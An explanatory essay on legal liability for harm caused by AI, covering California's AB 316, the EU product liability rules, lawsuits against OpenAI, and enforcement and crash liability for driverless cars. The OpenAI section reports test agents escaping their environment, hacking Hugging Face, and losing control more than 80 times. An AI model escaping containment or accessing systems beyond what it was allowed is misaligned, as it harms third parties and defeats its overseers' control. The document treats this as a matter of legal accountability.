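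Equal shares don't always work this well. If testing the model cost $1.2 million and prevented a loss of $2 million, it would be worth doing, but the vendor wouldn't do it because it would save only its $1 million share. Holmström found the same problem in teams. It would be better to charge the vendor for the flaw and each employer for its settings, but a court would then have to find out which of them caused each rejection. Good logs would make that much easier, so a court that can't tell might reasonably put the responsibility on whoever failed to keep them.

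Contracts can fix some of the problems with making only the employer or only the vendor pay. If only employers had to pay, large ones could refuse to buy software unless the vendor promised to cover any losses from a flaw, and the vendor would then test the model. A small employer probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms, which are more likely to limit the vendor's liability. If only the vendor had to pay, it could insist on approving every customer's settings.

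Testing also creates legal risk, because a company that measures rejection rates by age and finds a gap has produced evidence that an applicant's lawyer can request. If the law punished companies only for gaps they knew about, they might prefer not to test. Disparate impact law weakens this incentive, since a company can be liable for a gap it never measured.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

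Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, promoted it by citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in a letter on the University of San Diego's website that an AI has no bank account or insurance, so a victim who could blame only the AI would get nothing, and developers would have no reason to be careful. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

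Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's business records, and the customer sues. The company can't say that the agent did it on its own. But it can still use these defences:

- **Causation.** A failed disk had already destroyed the records before the agent touched them.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody in the industry had seen an agent do this, and the company had tested for every failure it knew about.
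- **Comparative fault.** The customer had switched off the backups, or another firm had given the agent the wrong instructions.
- **Other affirmative defences.** The customer sued too late, for instance, or had agreed to accept the risk.

The customer also still has to prove every part of the claim. In a negligence case that includes showing that the company was careless.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". It may be even narrower than its supporters hoped. An analysis for the California State Assembly justified the bill on the grounds that AI systems can behave in ways their developers can't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability. But AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A company that can't argue that the AI decided to do something can still argue that it had no way of knowing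 the AI would do it. Matthias's responsibility gap rests mostly on this second argument, so AB 316 leaves much of the gap open.

The institute's letter compares AI to a dog, whose negligent owner can't shift the blame to the animal. But California's rule for dog bites goes much further than AB 316 does for AI. A dog's owner has to pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to expect that it would.

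AB 316 is still useful because it stops a defendant from inviting the jury to blame a machine that can't pay damages. But jurors may shift some of that blame to the victim or the user, as mock jurors did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and AB 316 allows defendants to argue that the victim or the user was at fault.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union avoids some of these arguments by basing liability on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker was careless. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and earlier products stay under rules from 1985. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

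If a patient follows an AI app's advice on insulin doses and ends up in hospital, she can hold the company liable by showing that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. An app is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. She doesn't have to show what the developers did wrong.

Even so, she may find it very hard to show what happened inside the model. If she can present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

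- The company doesn't hand over the evidence.
- The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use, such as a recommendation of ten times the usual dose.

The patient may get all the evidence and still face excessive difficulty proving her case because the technology is so complex. If she then shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one. It can presume causation in a similar way. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

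These rules change what a company gains by hiding records or failing to keep them. In an ordinary lawsuit, missing logs often hurt the person who needs them to prove a claim. Under the directive, a company that can't produce its logs may have to prove that its product was safe, which is difficult without them.

The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to blame an AI's unpredictable behaviour. A court has to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and the directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm from a product designed to develop unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what experts anywhere could have known, not on what the company knew, and member states can remove it.

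But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless they use it only for work) and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Purely financial losses and discrimination don't qualify. Neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used the directive, nor could the executive in Matthias's lift, who missed a meeting but wasn't hurt.

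It also doesn't create claims against a business that merely uses a defective product. A hospital that ignored warnings about the insulin app would be liable, if at all, under the ordinary law of its country.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such cases. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but a court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could often have presumed that this caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

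Europe therefore lost common rules for suing companies that use AI, and for harms that the product rules don't cover. The loss matters less to rejected job applicants than to most claimants, because EU equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer in discrimination cases. A small business that loses money because of another company's AI gets no similar help proving its case.

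### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

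The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by testing models without enough safeguards when it knew they were dangerous and by misleading the public about its safety measures. Its other claim is public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI had removed protections from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

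OpenAI hasn't publicly blamed the agents in response to California's suit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with the attorney general's office, though the state accuses the company of stonewalling.

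Pusateri's argument could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can't easily say that nobody could have expected it. The argument may help OpenAI more on whether its precautions were reasonable, since companies often defend themselves by showing that they did what others in the industry do. Courts don't have to accept this defense, because a whole industry can be careless.

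The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If 80 incidents counted as one violation apiece for each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If a court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, the total could be enormous. Unless the court counts customers, its orders and the loss of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

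AB 316 isn't one of the two laws named on the first page of the complaint. It only removes a defence and doesn't give anyone a right to sue, so the state doesn't need it to bring the case. It could become relevant if OpenAI argued in court that its agents had acted autonomously.

A separate suit does rely on AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, alleging among other things that it had broken California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST uses AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls this suit "completely without merit".

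AB 316 may help LASST less than it seems. Even if OpenAI can't blame its agents, LASST has to prove that the company acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Showing that they tested the agents carelessly might not be enough. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, which here is LASST, not Hugging Face. LASST says the incident harmed it by diverting dozens of hours of staff time.

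LASST asks for court orders rather than damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it brought the case because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, wasn't doing anything. If companies harmed by AI agents prefer not to sue the agents' makers, liability rules will have little effect unless someone else can bring a case.

Both suits also affect what AI companies will want to publish. Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report released the same day. A lab that reads the complaint might decide to publish less about its next incident. California's suit gives labs some reason to publish more, because the state complains that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. A company that discloses part of its record now risks a claim that it misled people about the rest. Regular, mandatory incident reports would reduce this problem, since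 no lab could then gain an advantage by disclosing less than its competitors.

### Strict liability or negligence

Bonta's case depends heavily on showing that OpenAI was careless or misleading. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to show either, because whoever ran the activity pays for the harm it causes. According to an analysis of AB 316 for the California Legislature, negligence law already gives companies a financial reason to test and monitor their systems. It does, but only up to the level of care a court would require.

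Steven Shavell explained the difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to consider that harm when deciding how much of the activity to do. Suppose a company earns $100,000 a year from an AI system that causes $150,000 of harm to strangers even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the company takes the precautions and keeps the $100,000, while society as a whole is $50,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would lose $50,000 a year, so it would switch the system off or find a safer way to run it.

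Strict liability also spares the court from deciding what counts as reasonable care, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months and the defendant knows far more about it than anyone else. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was careful will look for precautions that no judge would have thought to require. It also has much less room, if any, to avoid paying by arguing that its AI did something unforeseeable.

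Opponents reply that strict liability can lead companies to shut down useful systems. Suppose the same AI system also gives its users and the public $120,000 of benefits that the company can't charge for. The total benefit of $220,000 is then more than the harm, but the company would still switch the system off because it pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit. This objection is strong for things like medical research tools, but much weaker for a product whose users already pay roughly what it is worth to them.

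A second difficulty arises if firms are strictly liable for harm caused by AI but not for harm caused by people doing the same work. Suppose a firm's human staff cause $200,000 of harm a year, of which $50,000 results from negligence, and an AI system would cause $120,000. The firm would pay $50,000 if it kept the staff and $120,000 if it used the AI, so it would have a reason to keep the staff even though strangers would suffer $80,000 more harm. This is the reverse of blame shifting, and just as wasteful. The best solution would be to hold the firm strictly liable for both, though that would be a large change for doctors and other professionals.

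Studies have found that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. One likely explanation is that hospitals have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries when those injuries cost them less. Galasso and Luo later found that a surge in lawsuits against suppliers of raw materials for medical implants led to much less innovation in implants. A supplier that earns very little from each implant may stop selling to implant makers if it could face a huge claim.

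AI companies could be in a similar position. A developer that charges a hospital a few cents per question may refuse medical customers if it has to pay for every injury. It would make more sense to put most of the strict liability on whoever runs the service and can price the risk, and to let that operator sue the developer for flaws in the model.

Mukherjee and Chang propose strict or no-fault schemes that would apply to whole enterprises and differ between sectors. Sector-specific rules could deal with many of these objections. For example, a no-fault fund for medical injuries could cover mistakes by both doctors and AI. But a fund that charged every hospital the same fee would give none of them a reason to be careful, so each hospital's fee would have to rise with the harm it caused.

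Neither rule works well against a company that can't pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can lose only $1 million, whether it causes $2 million of harm or $200 million. Lawmakers could require such companies to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies' testing.

### Do companies adopt AI to avoid blame?

No study seems to have shown that companies adopt AI because it lets them shift blame. The closest evidence is an experiment by Feier and colleagues, in which delegating to a machine helped people avoid punishment. But the experiment studied individuals rather than companies with lawyers and insurers, and it doesn't show that people delegated in order to avoid punishment.

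The court cases also don't show whether companies adopt AI to shift blame. They show what companies argued after something went wrong, and a company can think of such an argument long after it bought the software. Air Canada may have wanted a chatbot only because it was cheaper than call-centre staff. The studio in the invented film example would also have used AI even if it couldn't shift the blame.

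Researchers could use AB 316 to test whether companies adopted AI partly because they expected to blame it in court. They could compare how quickly businesses adopted AI in California and in similar states before and after the law took effect in January 2026, especially for work that often leads to lawsuits. If companies had counted on this defence, adoption in that work should have slowed in California. If their lawyers had already told them the defence wouldn't succeed, the law would have changed little. A study that found no effect also couldn't rule out other kinds of blame shifting.

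Contracts might reveal more. If a hospital will pay 20% more for the same software when the vendor agrees to cover any claims, the extra 20% is roughly what getting rid of the liability is worth to it. Researchers would need access to confidential contracts and a way to separate the wish to avoid blame from the ordinary wish to insure against a large loss.

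## Driverless cars: traffic tickets and crash liability

Traffic law depends on a driver at every step. Police stop the driver and write the ticket in the driver's name, and a driver who gets too many tickets can lose their licence. A driverless taxi has nobody in that role. Cars that only partly drive themselves still have a person behind the wheel, who may get more blame than they deserve.

### A U-turn with nobody to ticket

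In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Carrier Management (2025) reports that they wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", but told Waymo about the "glitch".

In Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, a San Bruno sergeant explained that California law let officers ticket only human drivers for moving violations. This is sensible for ordinary cars because the person who ran the red light pays, rather than a parent or employer who owns the car.

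Parking tickets go to the car's owner, so a driverless car can get one like any other car. Waymo got 8,309 of them in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026 and paid $957,008 in fines, or about $115 each, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The monthly number rose from about 350 in 2025 to more than 600 in 2026. Waymo's fleet may have grown too, so the increase doesn't show that the company ignores the fines, but a company could easily treat $115 as the price of stopping somewhere convenient.

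Waymo also decides how closely its cars follow traffic law. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that used to drive very politely and now bend traffic laws and drive impatiently around pedestrians. More assertive driving gets passengers to their destinations sooner, and it costs the company less when police can't ticket its cars. But the lack of tickets can't explain the change by itself, because police couldn't ticket the cars before the change either.

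### A notice instead of a fine

AB 1777, a California law from 2024, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Police have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026. The regulations in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* set out the procedure:

1. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself.
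2. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. Otherwise the officer sends it to the company and to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.
3. The company must give the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.
4. The DMV can ask for more evidence, such as camera footage and the car's steering and braking commands.

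Nothing else has to happen. A notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one, according to a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the rules as letting police "cite AV companies for moving violations", which makes a notice sound more like a ticket than it is.

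After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to report its own car. The California State Assembly paper warns that police have no clear way to check that the DMV received the notice. For now, a company has little reason to hide a notice, because notices carry no fine and the company could lose its permit for breaking the reporting rules. It would have more reason to hide them if the DMV began counting them against companies. There seems to be no public count of notices.

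A fine of a few hundred dollars wouldn't necessarily work better than a notice. The same software runs in many cars, so a report that helps engineers fix the cause of one illegal U-turn could prevent the same mistake across the whole fleet. A ticket given to a human driver corrects only that driver, at best. But a notice by itself doesn't give the company much reason to make the fix.

Applying the points system for human drivers to driverless cars would be difficult. California can suspend the licence of a driver who gets four points in a year. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, about as far as 4,700 people drive in a year at 13,000 miles each. Even if the cars broke the law much less often per mile than people do, they would reach four points quickly. A fair limit would have to count violations per mile.

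### Arizona, Texas and the UK

In Texas and Arizona, a company can be held responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator in such cases, whether or not that owner is in the car. Arizona lets police cite the company. But when a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into oncoming lanes in June 2024, he let it go without a ticket. According to the dispatch record, he couldn't give one to a computer. A law like Arizona's needs a simple way for an officer at the roadside to send the ticket to the company.

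The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company responsible for how its self-driving cars drive. A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or suspend its authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat for the way the car drives itself. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays crash victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

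### The freeway ban

California's power over permits has affected Waymo far more than any ticket could. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the incident on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

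Tickets for all four cars might have cost Waymo about $1,000. Instead, it lost its freeway service in California, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. It can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist in the car.

The ban also shifts the burden of proof to Waymo. The state has to show that a driver broke the law to enforce a ticket, but Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to freeways, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the ban stays in force in the meantime. This seems reasonable after an earlier fix failed. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and told federal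 regulators in June about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, then resumed the service later in the year.

Until April 2026, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but couldn't impose limited restrictions. In August 2023, after cars run by the robotaxi company Cruise had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet at the DMV's request. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and General Motors later stopped funding it. Cruise might have lost much less if it had given an honest account, because another driver had caused the first impact.

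A permit ban can also go too far if driverless cars crash less than people do, because it pushes passengers into more dangerous cars. According to Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than cars with human drivers, and 95% fewer serious crashes. Those averages are weak evidence of safety in construction zones at freeway speed, but the lack of tickets doesn't show that driverless cars crash more. Driverless cars could be safer on average and still leave police with nobody to hold responsible when the cars break the law.

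### Blaming the safety driver

When a car has both an automated system and a person behind the wheel, the person can take blame that belongs partly to the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes, found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone.

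The NTSB also found serious problems with Uber's system:

- The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
- Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to reduce false alarms.
- It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.
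- It had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

Operators in a moral crumple zone have little control, but Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Uber had made one person the last safeguard, even though people find it hard to stay alert for hours while a machine does nearly everything right. Convicting Vasquez may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it gives companies no reason to put a second person back in the car.

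Taking the safety driver out of the car may only move this problem to the remote assistants that Waymo and its competitors use. These assistants advise a car when it can't handle a situation, but they don't drive it. The California State Assembly paper notes that they need a driver's licence, which can be from another country. If a car follows bad advice and crashes, it would be easy to blame an assistant who had only a few seconds to study a camera view.

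### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Florida blamed both the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

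Tesla said McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the amount may still change.

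Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have paid for only a third of the harm. A company that bears only part of a loss has too little reason to prevent it. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but juries award them too unpredictably for companies to plan around.

The jury's verdict doesn't show that Arizona's prosecutors were wrong about Uber. The prosecutors would have needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while the jury only had to find Tesla's fault more likely than not. A civil jury can also assign each party a percentage of the blame, which a criminal court can't do.

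### Who was driving at the moment of the crash?

Lawmakers can hold the driver, the company, or whoever was in control liable for a crash. Each rule has a different effect on handovers of control just before the crash.

| Who is liable | Who gains from a last-second handover | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver, always | Nobody, because the driver pays either way | Who was in the driver's seat |
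| The company, if its system drove during the trip | Not the company, but a driver who takes over has less to lose by driving badly | Whether the system was on at any point |
| Whoever was in control at the moment of impact | The company, if the system hands over in time, or the driver, if they switch the system on | Exact times of every switch and warning, what the driver did, and sensor data |

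Making the driver liable is simple, but it rewards companies for keeping someone behind the wheel even when that person can't realistically prevent a crash. Making the company liable works well for robotaxis, which have no driver to share the blame. With private cars, it could make owners careless about worn brakes or how they drive after taking over from the software.

Basing liability on control can reward dangerous software, even though it sounds like the fairest rule. Suppose a car that is driving itself detects a stopped truck ahead. If it keeps control and brakes hard, there is a 40% chance of a crash that causes $1 million of harm. If it sounds an alarm and hands over to a driver who is reading, the chance is 80%. If liability depends only on who has control at the moment of impact, braking costs the company $400,000 on average and handing over costs it nothing. If the company remains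 liable for ten seconds after a handover, handing over costs it $800,000 on average, which gives it a good reason to program the car to brake.

The UK's 2024 act applies a similar idea to criminal charges. When the car asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, that person keeps their immunity for a transition period.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The software may simply have been unable to cope, so this isn't evidence that Tesla was trying to avoid blame. But anyone who checked only whether Autopilot was on at the moment of impact would wrongly conclude that it wasn't involved. NHTSA therefore requires companies to report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds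 before impact.

California's rules for autonomous vehicles also require the car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form nobody can edit, and the company must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is long enough to cover most handovers. But sensor data may not show whether the driver got a warning or was looking at the road, so a good record would include that information too. The rules also don't apply to driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, where disputes over who was in control are most likely.

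In the Benavides case, the victims' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding crash data, which an expert they hired recovered from the car's computer. Tesla said its mistakes weren't deliberate. Courts could discourage companies from losing or withholding data by presuming that the automated system was in control unless the company produces the records. Europe's new product rules similarly presume a defect when a company doesn't hand over evidence.
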